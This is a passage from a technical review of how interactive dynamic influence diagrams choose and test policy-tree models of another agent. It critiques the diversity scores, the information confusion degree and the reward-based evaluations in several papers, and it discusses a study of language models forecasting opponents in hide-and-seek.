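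A record of only the careful player, split at the start of each game, gives no variety. Every assembled tree is the careful tree, perhaps with a gap, and the network can only reproduce it. If *i* then meets the gambler, it is in the same position as in the first section, when the gambler was missing from its list. A longer record of the same player would not help. The rewards in the experiments do not show how *i* would perform in this case, because the test opponents came from the model node (discussed in a later section).

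Variations on the record can still be useful when *j* produced it. With few games, *i* cannot be sure what *j* does at rarely visited nodes, and several plausible trees represent this uncertainty better than one. The spread of the generated trees does not measure this uncertainty, because it depends on the noise and on how the program mixes the paths. Generating ten thousand trees from 20 paths adds no evidence about *j*.

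Genetic search can produce unrecorded behaviours through mutation, but selection would discard the decoy fugitive from the previous section. By contrast, an autoencoder trained on records of the decoy would reproduce its flights without needing information about their purpose. If it were trained only on fugitives that head for the safe house, however, it would have no examples of decoy behaviour to build on.

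## Choosing which policy trees to keep

Sampling, evolutionary search and neural networks can all produce far more trees than an I-DID can hold. The experiments usually put about ten in the model node, so the program needs a rule for choosing them.

### How much of the space a list can cover

In the tiger problem, *j* has 2,187 possible policy trees at *T* = 3 and 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, at *T* = 4. The fugitive in the UAV problem has about 5 × 10¹⁴ at *T* = 3. If *j* were equally likely to follow any of its trees, a list of ten would include the one it follows with probability 0.46% in the tiger problem at *T* = 3 and about 1 in 1.4 million at *T* = 4.

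If all policy trees are equally probable, any ten are equally likely to include *j*'s true behaviour, whether they are almost identical or have nothing in common. If some trees are more probable than others, the ten most probable are the most likely to include it, whether or not they are varied. In the 2022 paper, Pan and colleagues justify diversity by the intuition that a varied set is more likely to contain *j*'s true behaviour, but that does not follow in either case.

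A selector can therefore improve on these odds only by using prior knowledge of *j* or by relying on near matches, which are trees that differ from the true one but call for the same response from *i*. Near matches help a great deal in small problems. For planning purposes, the 2,187 three-step tiger trees fall into only 27 groups of 81, and all the trees in a group count as the same behaviour. Ten trees drawn at random include one with the right behaviour about 31% of the time.

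### Path diversity and frame diversity

The two scores in the 2022 paper count the distinct parts of a set of trees. Let $n_t$ be the number of different partial paths that run from the root to an action at step *t*. Let $m_t$ be the number of different frames, where a frame is the top *t* layers of a tree. Then

$$D_{\text{path}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{n_t}{|\Omega_j|^{t-1}}, \qquad D_{\text{frame}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{n_t + m_t}{|\Omega_j|^{t-1}}.$$

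Pan and colleagues abbreviate these to MDP and MDF (this MDP has nothing to do with Markov decision processes). Their example has four three-step trees and two observations:

| Steps | Partial paths | Frames | Divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Path diversity is 2 + 5/2 + 12/4 = 7.5, and frame diversity is 4 + 8/2 + 16/4 = 12.

The divisor is the number of partial paths of that length in one tree, so a single complete tree always has a path diversity of *T*. Pan and colleagues chose it to give short sequences more weight, because *j*'s early actions affect the interaction at once. To see how strong the weighting is, take a tree, change one action at step *t* and add the result to the set. If the new paths are not there already, path diversity rises by

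$$\frac{T-t+1}{|\Omega_j|^{t-1}}.$$

In the three-step tiger game, this is 3 at the root, 1 at the second step and 1/4 at a leaf. In a four-step UAV tree, it is 4 at the root and 1/64 at a leaf.

This weighting suits a chase, where an early turn changes the fugitive's position at every later step. It suits the tiger problem less well. Suppose *i* starts with no idea which door hides the tiger, and listens. If *j* opens a door in that step, the tiger's location is redrawn, but the odds stay even, and the growl *i* hears raises its belief to 0.85 either way. *j*'s second action matters more because it can make that growl out of date. Yet the score gives the first action three times the weight of each second action.

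Frame diversity also increases when a tree combines old paths in a new way. Suppose the set contains the careful player and the gambler, and the candidate is a hybrid that gambles after a growl on the left and plays carefully after a growl on the right. Each of the hybrid's four paths is already in one of those two trees, so adding it does not change path diversity. Frame diversity rises by 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, because the top two layers, taken together, are new and so is the whole tree.

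Both scores are too low for plain behaviour. If the set contains the careful tree, adding the listener, which never opens a door, raises path diversity by only 0.5, because two of the listener's four paths are already in the set. A tree that opens a door at the first step, before listening, would add 3. This may explain why, in the 2022 paper, path diversity led to poor rewards against one tiger opponent that Pan and colleagues describe as rather monotonous.

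The program in that paper uses the scores only to decide when to stop sampling, so they do less selecting than the term "top-*K*" implies. Frame diversity accepts every tree except an exact duplicate of one already on the list, because any other tree counts as a new frame at the last layer. Path diversity also stops at a recombination such as the hybrid. Neither rule compares one new tree with another. Unless the program did more than the published algorithm, some of the difference in reward between the two versions may come from which trees the sampler happened to draw.

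The method in the 2024 paper does choose from a pool, looking for the *K* trees that together have the highest score. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten trees from 100, which is too many to check. For either diversity score, a program can instead start with an empty list and keep adding the tree that raises the score most. Because the scores count distinct items, this shortcut always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

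### The information confusion degree

The confidence score in the 2024 paper is called the information confusion degree (ICD). Pan and colleagues regard the decoder's choice of action at a node as unreliable if the output for the runner-up is close behind. Their score for a set of trees is

$$-\sum_{H}\sum_{n} \ln(1+h_n)\; p_n \ln p_n,$$

where $p_n$ is the output for the chosen action at node *n* of tree *H*, and $h_n$ is the node's height. The weights $\ln(1+h_n)$ are the ones used in training.

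The program is supposed to keep the trees with the highest score. As printed, that favours doubtful choices over confident ones, because −*p* ln *p* is zero when *p* = 1 and largest when *p* is about 0.37:

| Output for the chosen action | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 |
| 0.37 | 0.368 |
| 0.25 | 0.347 |
| 0.05 | 0.150 |

A three-step tiger tree with an output of 0.9 at every node scores 0.60, while one with 0.5 at every node scores 2.20. The program would keep the second. The paper contradicts itself by specifying the maximum value of the ICD and then describing the aim as "minimal information confusion".

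Minimising the score would rank an output of 0.9 above 0.5, but it would rank 0.25 equal to 0.5 and 0.05 above both. Outputs that low can occur because the decoder's outputs at a node need not add up to 1, and they are likely where the record has a gap. Maximising the sum of $\ln(1+h_n)\ln p_n$ would avoid the problem, because $\ln p$ always rises with $p$.

The ICD adds up the scores of separate trees, so the highest-scoring set is the *K* trees with the highest individual scores. These could all be versions of one tree that differ in a single leaf. Even if corrected, the score would measure only how clearly the decoder reproduces patterns in its training trees.

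### Do higher scores bring higher rewards?

In the 2022 paper, Pan and colleagues varied the number of known trees, *M*, and the number of added trees, *K*, and plotted *i*'s average reward against the diversity of the resulting list of trees. In the tiger problem, reward rose with both path diversity (between about −35 and −15) and frame diversity (between about −25 and −5). In the UAV problem, reward rose steadily with frame diversity but dipped slightly at one point with path diversity. They conclude that diversity improves *i*'s decisions, though they give no correlation coefficients.

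The plots cannot support that conclusion, because changing *M* and *K* also changes the length of the list. Adding a tree can never lower either score, so longer lists tend to score higher. They may also earn more for reasons other than diversity, such as including more of the trees that *i* knew to be realistic. A fair test would compare lists with the same *M* and *K* but different diversity.

The plotted values are also hard to reconcile with the formula. The formula gives every list a path diversity of at least 3 at *T* = 3 and at least 4 at *T* = 4, but the axis for the tiger problem runs from 2 to 5. The four trees in the worked example score 7.5, which is above the top of that axis. Pan and colleagues may have rescaled the scores or computed them differently.

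The 2024 paper does the same with frame diversity and the ICD, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the tiger problem, reward rose with frame diversity and then levelled off, while the results for the ICD were less stable, with an upward trend at *T* = 4. In the UAV problem, reward followed the ICD more closely than frame diversity. The ICD is a sum over trees, so it too rises with *K*, and the rescaled scores don't show how far apart the lists were.

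Pan and colleagues also compare the frame diversity of lists selected by each score. In the UAV problem, lists selected by the ICD end up less diverse as *K* grows, which they take as a sign that the ICD selects better. But a list chosen to maximise frame diversity must be at least as diverse as any other list of the same size from the same pool, so the gap would appear whichever score was better for *i*. Their curves also fluctuate at small *K*, although the highest possible diversity cannot fall as *K* rises. Either the program did not find the most diverse lists, or it used a new pool each time.

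The paper's comparison of seven algorithms is more informative, because three of the lists had ten autoencoder trees each and differed only in how the program selected them. In the tiger problem, Pan and colleagues do not list random selection among the methods that beat the original one. In the four-step UAV problem, the ICD did best. This is some evidence that selection matters, but if the program really maximised the printed formula, the ICD did well by keeping the trees the decoder was least sure about.

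### Variety

A selection method can favour trees that differ from one another, trees that are likely given the data, or trees that change what *i* should do. Variety is the natural choice if *i* has no idea which trees are probable, because a varied set might include a near match. Selecting for variety also requires no payoffs or records once the trees exist.

The difficulty is that two trees can look very different and still call for the same plan. Take the standard three-step tiger game with an even starting belief, and suppose that *j* opens the left door at every step in one tree and the right door at every step in another. Either way, the tiger's location is redrawn each time, so *i* never has more than one useful growl and should listen three times, for −3. A list with either tree leads to this plan, and adding the other tree to the list gains nothing. Compare that with the careful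 player and the gambler:

| Two trees for *j* | Path diversity | Frame diversity | What *i* loses by planning for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open left, always open right | 6 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Careful player, gambler | 5 | 7.5 | 5.7 if *j* is careful, 2.8 if *j* gambles |

Against the careful player, *i* should open a door after two matching growls, a plan worth 2.7. Against the gambler, the same plan is worth −5.75, so *i* does better to listen throughout, which is worth −3. Both diversity scores rank the useless pair of blind openers above the useful pair, and no two trees can score higher than the blind openers.

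Research on game-playing programs has run into a similar problem. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are methods that build up a population of strategies for a game, usually to approximate an equilibrium. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) points out that populations can score higher on earlier diversity measures without getting closer to an equilibrium, and proposes a measure tied to that goal. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) compares a new method with the one based on that measure. With equal budgets, the new method came closer to equilibrium in every game reported. Adding a diversity term to it helped most in Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, and gave smaller or inconsistent gains elsewhere. An I-DID plans a best response instead of an equilibrium, so these results apply only by analogy, but they give little reason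 to expect variety alone to be enough.

### Likelihood

Selecting the most probable trees gives *i* the best chance of having *j*'s exact behaviour on its list. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) makes the related point that training an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners requires both a diverse pool of partners and a prior distribution over them, and that researchers often neglect the prior.

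Ignoring probabilities can greatly reduce *i*'s expected reward in the tiger problem. As in an earlier example, suppose *i* is 92% sure that the tiger is on the left and has two steps left. Its list has four trees for *j*: listen twice, open right twice, open left twice, and open right and then left. No set of four two-step trees scores higher on path or frame diversity. If *i* gives the four trees equal weights, it expects *j* to move the tiger with probability 0.75, so it opens the right door at once and expects a total reward of 0.2. But if *j* listens in 90% of games, *i* could expect about 4.4 by listening first and then opening the right door only if it hears another growl on the left.

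But choosing trees by likelihood alone can waste places on the list. Suppose the records suggest that *j* is the careful player with probability 0.5, the gambler with probability 0.2, and the biased player, who differs from the careful one only in a final action, with probability 0.3. With room for two trees, the most likely pair is careful and biased, which includes the true one 80% of the time, compared with 70% for careful and gambler. But *i*'s best plan is the same against the biased player as against the careful one, so adding the biased tree leaves *i* no better off than keeping the careful tree alone. If *i* instead keeps the careful and gambler trees and transfers the biased player's weight to the careful tree, *i* can recognise some of the gambler's door openings from the creaks and earns about 0.15 more per game.

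### Effect on the subject agent's decision

The third possible aim is to keep trees that require different responses. Conroy and colleagues gave an example from the UAV problem in which the same interception works against two quite different routes the fugitive takes to the base. Their value equivalence test can merge trees that need different plans, as in the one-step chase, so a better test is to measure how well the plan for one tree does against the other.

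*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) develops a score of this kind for cooperative agents. The paper treats differences between two partners as superficial if the same best response works equally well with both. In the paper's example, a learner must go to the same landmark as its partner. Training with partners who take many different routes to landmark A teaches the learner only to go to A, whereas training with two partners who go to different landmarks teaches it to follow its partner.

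To compute the score, the program fills a table in which $C_{jk}$ is the reward when partner *j* meets the best response to partner *k*. For *K* partners, their formula simplifies to

$$(2K-1)\sum_{j} C_{jj} \;-\; 2\sum_{j \neq k} C_{jk}.$$

The score is high if each response works well with its own partner and badly with the others. For the careful player and the gambler, it is 3 × (2.72 − 3) − 2 × (−3 − 5.75), or about 16.7. For the two blind openers it is −6, so this score reverses the ranking in the table above. In experiments on three cooperative games, learners trained with partners generated this way did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal partners than learners trained on varied actions or routes.

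The formula needs a change before *i* can use it against a rival. Its first term favours partners the learner does well with, which makes sense if everyone shares the reward and useless partners are rare. A chaser using it would favour fugitives that are easy to catch. Scoring only the loss from using the wrong response would avoid this bias.

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to choosing a subset from an existing pool, which is closer to top-*K* selection. It describes each partner's best response by how often certain events occur in play, and chooses the partners whose best responses differ most. Choosing partners by how much they themselves differ produced less varied best responses.

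*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) looks for a smallest set of responses that includes a best one for every possible partner. In a two-step tiger game with an even starting belief, *j* has 27 possible trees, but *i* should listen twice against all of them, so one response is enough and the list needs only one of *j*'s trees, which can be any of the 27. If *i* starts 92% sure that the tiger is on the left, two responses are enough, one for *j*'s trees that begin by listening and one for those that begin by opening a door.

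A selector could combine likelihood with the effect on *i*. For each plausible tree *m*, let $L(m,k)$ be what *i* loses by using the best response to tree *k* when *j* follows *m*. The program would then look for the list *S* that minimises

$$\sum_m \Pr(m)\, \min_{k \in S} L(m,k).$$

This would produce variety without a separate score for it, because adding a second tree that requires the same response would not reduce the sum. The probabilities would still have to come from records or prior knowledge of *j*.

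In the 2022 paper, Pan and colleagues call choosing trees by their effect on *i*'s decisions an obvious next improvement, but object that *i* cannot measure that effect until it has finished building its model. Solving *i*'s diagram against one tree at a time would avoid this circularity. For a pool of 100 trees, this would mean solving 100 fairly small diagrams and evaluating each of the 100 resulting plans against every tree, which is 10,000 evaluations. The result would be approximate, because the formula assumes that *i* knows which tree on its list is the closest match, whereas in play *i* has to work that out from what it hears.

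## Testing a set of opponent models by average reward

Researchers judge a set of candidate trees by how much *i* earns when it plans with that set. The usual test is a simulation:

1. Choose a policy tree for *j* to follow. This is its true behaviour.
2. Put one method's trees in the model node and solve *i*'s diagram.
3. Play a game of *T* steps in which both agents follow their policies, and add up *i*'s rewards.
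4. Repeat the game many times and average the totals.
5. Do the same for every other method, changing only the trees in the model node.

Pan and colleagues averaged over 50 games in both the 2022 paper on sampling and the 2024 paper on autoencoders. Within each paper, they used the same solver for every method, so any real difference in *i*'s average reward comes from the trees. Whether the better trees would also help against an unknown opponent depends mainly on how the researcher chooses *j*'s true behaviour.

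### Where the test opponents come from

Suppose one method lists only the careful player, and another lists the careful player and the gambler with equal weights. In the standard three-step tiger game, *i* opens a door after any two matching growls if it plans with the shorter list. If it plans with the longer one, a creak at the second step makes it listen instead. These are its expected total rewards:

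| True behaviour of *j* | Careful tree only | Careful tree and gambler's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Careful player | 2.72 | 2.15 |
| Gambler | −5.75 | −3.14 |

If every test opponent is careful, the shorter list gives an average reward 0.57 higher than the longer one. If the researcher draws opponents equally from the longer list, the longer list's average is 1.02 higher. The two lists give the same average reward when the gambler plays 18% of the games, so which method looks better depends on the choice of test opponents.

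The I-DID papers have made this choice in different ways:

| Paper | Runs per average | True behaviour of *j* |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Doshi, 2014 | 200 for exact methods, 50 for approximate ones | Drawn from *i*'s own belief over its candidates |
| Pan and colleagues, 2021 (records) | 100 | One of the eight models that had produced the records |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2021 (genetic search) | 10 | One of 20 candidate models |
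| Pan and colleagues, 2022 (sampling) | 50 | A known tree or a newly sampled one. In a separate test, a random tree on none of the lists |
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 (autoencoder) | 50 | A tree from the model node |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 (swarms) | 20 | A candidate tree. In a separate test, four random trees that were not among the candidates |

Drawing *j* from *i*'s own belief suited Zeng and Doshi, who wanted to know how much reward their approximations lost. With an exact solution, the average reward should approach the expected value the diagram gives, so the test checks the solver but cannot show whether the list of models was good.

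The 2024 paper is about unknown behaviour, but its test draws the true behaviour from the model node, where *i* already has it. The paper also does not specify which method's model node it means, although the methods had different lists. If each method was tested against trees from its own list, the methods faced different opponents. *i* would earn 2.72 with a list containing only the careful tree and −3 with a list containing only the gambler's, even though *i* plans perfectly in both cases. If all the methods were tested against trees from one generated list, those without that list were at a disadvantage.

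The 2022 paper has this second problem in its main test. The opponents included trees generated by the new sampling methods, but the baseline planned against only the known trees. In one version, *i* had four known trees and four sampled ones, so the baseline lacked half of the larger list. A higher reward for the larger list shows that it helps to know the trees from which the tester picks. The 2025 paper omits its baseline's results against the generated opponents because the baseline could not fully cope with behaviours outside its own set.

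Both papers also ran tests with opponents that were on none of the lists, which is closer to the stated problem. But excluding every listed tree means these tests can't measure how often a generator produces an opponent's exact behaviour, which is its purpose. The 2022 paper based both its random opponents and its sampled trees on the initial models, so the opponents may have resembled those trees more than independent opponents would.

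Agent *i* can be prepared for a tree that is not on the list. In the standard three-step tiger game, where *j*'s trees produce only 27 different behaviours, a list of eight trees with different behaviours prepares *i* for 29% of the trees not on it.

### How many games a comparison needs

Rewards in the tiger problem vary a great deal because the wrong door costs 100. Take the plan of opening a door after two matching growls in the standard three-step game:

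| True behaviour of *j* | Total of 8 | Total of −3 | Total of −102 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful player | 72% | 26% | 2% | 2.72 | 16.6 |
| Gambler | 42.5% | 50% | 7.5% | −5.75 | 27.9 |

Much of the variation comes from how often *i* meets the tiger. Against the careful player, there is a 32% chance that *i* never meets it in 50 games, and each meeting lowers the 50-game average by about 2.

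If two methods are equally good, and each plays *n* independent games with standard deviation *s*, their averages will differ by more than

$$1.96\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

in only about 5% of comparisons. With *s* = 30 and *n* = 50, this margin is about 12. Smaller gaps could easily be chance.

That test is coarse compared with the differences that matter here. Against the gambler, *i* does 2.75 better by listening three times than by following the plan in the table. About 400 games would bring the margin down to 2.75, but the test would still miss the difference half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 800 games.

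Zeng and colleagues averaged rewards over ten runs. In their three-step tiger comparison, the evolved trees scored about 13 points higher than the original method. That gap exceeds the margin of error only if the standard deviation across runs is below about 15, or about 14 after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating it from ten runs.

Zeng and Doshi, like Zeng and colleagues, drew error bars one standard deviation long, which show how much individual runs vary. The uncertainty in an average over $n$ runs is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about seven for 50 runs, so overlapping bars do not show that two methods are equally good.

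Some standard deviations in the 2025 paper are hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues report an average reward of 3.56 for PSB, with a standard deviation of 0.12, in a five-step tiger game with three other agents. Under the standard payoffs, possible totals are 11 apart, so an average of 3.56 requires a standard deviation of at least 4.6 for single games, or 0.65 for averages of 50 games. The version with several agents may use different payoffs, but 0.12 is probably not the spread of single games.

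Of the three recent papers, only that one reports significance tests. It gives 54 *p*-values from paired *t*-tests, which compare two methods using the differences between matched results, and 51 are below 0.05. One is 0.0019 for the hypothesis that ACB beats genetic search in the four-step UAV problem against unlisted opponents, although the text reports that genetic search did better. These results would not conflict if the tests were two-sided, because a low value would then show only that the methods differed. This would also explain the apparent reversal between PSB and ACB mentioned earlier.

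Running more games against the same opponents shows more precisely how well each method does against them, but gives little evidence of how well it would do against others. The 2025 paper used four unlisted opponents. If two methods were equally good against opponents in general, there would still be a 1 in 8 chance that one of them did better against all four.

Researchers do not need to simulate small problems. Once both policies are fixed, a program can go through every combination of observations and add up the rewards, weighted by their probabilities. In the three-step tiger game, *i* can hear 36 sequences of sounds and *j* can hear four, which gives only 144 combinations. The exact calculation removes the luck of individual games, but results still vary between opponents and between repeated runs of a random tree generator. Running 50 games with a single list does not measure this variation.

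### Run times that appear in more than one paper

The 2024 paper also compares how long the methods take. Its times for sampling with frame diversity are identical to the 2022 paper's, but the 2022 times are for seven known trees and the 2024 caption refers to generating ten. Both descriptions could be correct if the earlier program added three trees to the seven. The two papers list the same computer, so reusing the times is not necessarily unfair to either method.

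However, sampling slows down sharply as the number of known trees rises. In the 2024 paper's reward tests, the original method had six known tiger trees. The table compares the times in seconds.

| Problem | Steps | Sampling, as printed in 2024 | Sampling with six known trees, from 2022 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 442.94 | 76.32 | 2.09 |
| Tiger | 4 | 573.85 | 100.74 | 5.36 |
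| UAV | 3 | 81.96 | 10.46 | 9.23 |
| UAV | 4 | 97.40 | 22.30 | 41.84 |

With six known trees, the autoencoder's speed advantage in the three-step tiger problem falls from a factor of 212 to 37. In the four-step UAV problem, the autoencoder becomes slower than the other method.

Pan and colleagues also say that the autoencoder's running time grows linearly with the horizon, but two horizons are too few to show this. In the UAV problem, the time rose from 9 to 42 seconds, roughly in proportion to the number of nodes per tree, which rose from 21 to 85 and grows exponentially with the horizon.

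The 2025 paper repeats the running times from the 2024 paper for the original method and for genetic search at three and four steps, so these are not new measurements. The 2025 paper also kept 12 trees instead of ten. These differences don't affect the rewards, but a fair comparison of speed would run every method again with the same number of trees.

### Whether a high reward shows a correct model

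Agent *i* can earn as much reward with a wrong model of *j* as with the right one. For example, if *j* is the blind opener from the previous section that always opens the left door, and *i*'s only candidate model is the one that always opens the right, then all of *i*'s forecasts are wrong. But *i* still listens three times for a total reward of −3, as it would if it knew *j*'s true model.

A partly correct model can do worse than one that is always wrong. If *j* is the gambler and *i*'s only candidate is the careful player, the candidate's predictions are right at the first step, wrong at the second and right half the time at the third. Half of its predictions are therefore correct, compared with none in the previous example. Yet *i* loses 2.75 per game by relying on it, because *i* needed to predict *j*'s action at the second step.

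Zeng and Doshi found something similar with an approximation that groups *j*'s candidates by their next action. In the tiger problem this leaves at most three groups at each step, but it discards the information about which action belongs with which history. In their example, *i* comes to believe that *j* might open the right door, listen once and then open a door again, which none of the original candidates would do. In ten-step games with 100 candidates, *i*'s average reward was within one standard deviation of the exact method's when the approximation was fine enough. That is a loose standard, for the reason given above, but the result fits the idea that many errors in a model of *j* reduce *i*'s reward only slightly.

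Such errors may not matter if *i* will only play one kind of game. They do matter if the payoffs change or if researchers want to conclude that a method has found *j*'s true behaviour. In the 2024 paper, Pan and colleagues infer from the rewards that their method can accurately generate *j*'s true behaviours, but reward alone does not support this conclusion.

### Payoff and prediction in a game of hide-and-seek

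*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured reward and prediction separately for language models playing repeated hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker gets 1 if the choices are the same and −1 if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. A match has 50 rounds, and the main live tests had 20 matches per condition.

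The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew the exact probability of every action. Three followed simple rules. One chose at random with a bias, one learned from its rewards, and one repeated its action after a win and switched after a loss. The others resembled the levels of nesting in an I-DID. At level 0, the opponent estimated how often the model chose each action. At levels 1 and 2, it treated the model as a lower-level learner.

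In this game, a forecast affects the payoff only by being above or below 0.5. If the opponent will choose action 1 with probability 0.6, a seeker who forecasts 0.99 chooses action 1, just like one who forecasts 0.6. A forecast of 0.45 is much closer to the true probability than 0.99, but it leads to the other action and lowers the average payoff by 0.4 per round. The tiger problem has a similar threshold, since *i* opens a door on its last step only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

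Xie and colleagues therefore used three kinds of test. They measured payoff in live matches and tested forecasts on recorded matches, where every version of a model received the same history. In the third kind, they gave the model information it would normally have to infer, such as the opponent's type or beliefs.

Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on good replies improved its play against the level-2 opponent. As the seeker, it went from losing 13.5 points per match to winning 2.3, and as the hider, from losing 14.4 to losing 1.2. A version that also learned to write out its predictions improved in both roles too. On recorded matches, however, that version's predictions were much less accurate than answering 0.5 every time, with a mean squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052. The recorded test covered only six matches and used a different response format from live play, so it does not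 show exactly what the model predicted while playing.

The table gives the forecast errors from four of the comparisons. The comparisons used different sets of matches, so the errors can be compared only within a row.

| Model and change | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: train on good replies and written predictions | 0.168 | 0.131 |
| Qwen, trained on action probabilities: stop telling it the opponent's type and settings | 0.012 | 0.052 |
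| Qwen, trained further on action probabilities: leave those details out of half the examples | 0.049 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4: replace its own estimate of the opponent's belief with the true one | 0.043 | 0.015 |

The second row shows that a model can forecast well when the type of opponent is given as input, but much worse when the type must be inferred from play. Training with some of the details missing recovered part of the lost accuracy, but forecasts for level-0 opponents got worse, and those for level-2 opponents were not clearly better than a constant forecast of 0.5.

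Supplying the true belief also improved the choices of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which picked the better action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36. True beliefs led to better choices than beliefs taken from other matches, so the content mattered, not just the presence of a number. Without the true belief, the model reported the opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant answer, and asking it to report them did not reliably improve its forecasts.

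In I-DID terms, GPT-5.4 was better at responding to a correct model of *j* than at finding one. A low average reward could come from a poor list of trees or from poor planning with a good list. Supplying the correct model of *j* is one way to tell these causes apart.

The study also shows that the payoff depends strongly on the opponent. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions and choices, one Qwen model playing as the seeker won 38.3 points per match against the opponent that repeats winning choices and switches after losses. It won 1.0 against the level-2 opponent and lost 8.6 against GPT-5.4. In another training run, each part of the model's answer followed from the previous part more than 99% of the time, but the forecast at the start of the answer was worse than always forecasting 0.5, and the model lost an average of 4.4 points per match.

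Xie and colleagues calculated most of their intervals by resampling whole matches, because rounds within a match depend on each other. They note that these intervals do not cover differences between training runs. In the main forecasting comparisons, they counted an invalid or missing answer as an error of 1, so a model could not improve its score by failing to answer. The 2025 I-DID paper instead has blanks where its baseline failed.

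The evidence comes from one game with two actions, where simple reactions and reasoning about beliefs often lead to the same choice. An I-DID also computes its best response from an explicit forecast of *j*'s action. Researchers can read this forecast directly from the chance node for that action, so the prediction scores missing from I-DID papers would be easy to add.

### A sounder test

The tester should choose the opponents before running any method and keep them out of the known trees, the training records and the tuning of settings. If a method then generates one of these opponents, that opponent should stay in the test, because the method is meant to generate opponents it was not given.

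The opponents also need to come from a source that does not favour any method. With human records, the tester could set aside some players entirely and learn trees from the others. With simulated agents, a separate program could produce the opponents, as ZSC-Eval trains its own partners to test how well agents cooperate with strangers. Opponents from an independent source may still be unrealistic. *Fig* (2026) describes a system that automatically writes opponents to draw out particular behaviours from an agent. It reports that human reviewers found only 13 of 30 episodes realistic when the opponent was fully scripted.

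Every method should have the same number of trees. In the 2024 tiger test, the original method had six and the others had ten. The tester could add four random complete trees to the original method's six, which would show whether the new trees are better than arbitrary ones. The methods should also use the same rule for weighting their trees and the same fallback when an observation fits none of the trees.

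The average reward of a planner that knows *j*'s true tree is an upper bound for each opponent. In the standard three-step tiger game, the bound is 2.72 against the careful player and −3 against the gambler. With only the careful tree in its list, *i* falls short of these bounds by 0 and 2.75 respectively, and with both trees by 0.57 and 0.14. These shortfalls are easier to compare than raw rewards because a method does not score worse just for facing a difficult opponent. Listening at every step gives −3, which is a useful lower benchmark, and *i* does worse than this against the gambler with either list.

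When *j* is a partner, the upper bound applies only to *i*'s response to what *j* already does. *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* gives an example in which two agents on a grid can each collect 15 alone, or meet on a square worth 10 and earn 40 together. Each agent expects the other to go for its own 15 and does the same, so the team gets 30, which is 10 less than it could have earned. Both predictions are correct, and neither agent can do better by changing only its own plan.

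The test should report prediction scores along with the rewards. At each step, the program can compare the diagram's probabilities for *j*'s action with what *j* does, and compare the resulting error with that of giving every action equal probability. It should report each step's error separately, because in the three-step tiger game a mistake about *j*'s second action can greatly reduce *i*'s reward, while a mistake about the third has no effect on it.

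Finally, the intervals should reflect the variation between opponents and between repeated runs of each generator. For the standard three-step tiger game, a program can calculate the exact reward against all 27 behaviours that matter to *i*, so the only uncertainty left comes from the generator's randomness. Larger problems require a sample of opponents. If one method's advantage averages 2 points but varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 5, the tester needs about 24 opponents to reduce the margin of error to 2 points, however many games *i* plays against each.

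## Deciding when another method fits better

An I-DID suits a small problem with known rules, in which one agent has to respond well to another whose aims may differ from its own. Another method will usually do better if the problem is larger, if the agents form a team, or if nobody can write down the rules. The categories below mostly follow Albrecht and Stone's survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*.

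### What an I-DID requires and provides

The modeller has to fill in a table for how the agents' actions change the state, another for how accurate their observations are, and a third for *i*'s rewards. The methods in earlier sections learn or generate *j*'s behaviour, but they take these tables as given.

The problem also has to be small. Zeng and Doshi solved the tiger problem exactly for 14 steps in about two hours, after merging candidate models that behave alike. On the 3 × 3 UAV grid, the same method took four and a half minutes for six steps and ran out of memory at eight. On the 5 × 5 grid, eight steps took over 11 hours even with an approximate method. A cruder approximation, which groups candidates by their next action, took 42 minutes, but at six steps it earned only about 60% of the other approximation's reward. Later work extended the horizon to 20 steps or more on the smaller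 problems by comparing partial policy trees.

*An Influence Diagram framework for acting under influence by agents* (2008) reports that a related method also had severe complexity problems, even in simple scenarios. These problems came from the size of the relevant past, since an agent's best choice can depend on everything it has done and observed so far.

Each additional agent needs its own model node, and most experiments have only one other agent. Deeper nesting also takes much more computation. In Zeng and Doshi's tests, an approximate solution of the tiger problem took about one second for eight steps at level 1, but almost seven minutes for six steps at level 2. This may matter little when the other agents are people. According to the survey, Camerer and colleagues analysed human play and found that people reason about one or two levels deep on average.

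In return, the researcher can read the probability of each of *j*'s actions from the diagram before every step and trace it back to the candidates and their weights. Pan and colleagues call I-DIDs inherently explainable for this reason. But the explanation is only as informative as the candidates. A policy tree shows what *j* will do but not why, and a long one has too many nodes to read easily.

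An I-DID also does not require the agents to share goals or play an equilibrium. According to the survey's table of assumptions, the other agent may act randomly or change its behaviour. The method does assume that states and actions are discrete and that multiple other agents choose independently of each other.

### Equilibrium methods

Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) contains decision and utility nodes for every agent. It represents *j*'s action as a decision that *j* makes to maximise its own payoff, whereas an I-DID represents it as a chance node that *i* predicts. The modeller must therefore know *j*'s payoff to use a MAID.

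The solution to a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a set of equilibrium strategies, one for every agent. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses MAIDs in this way to study learning agents.

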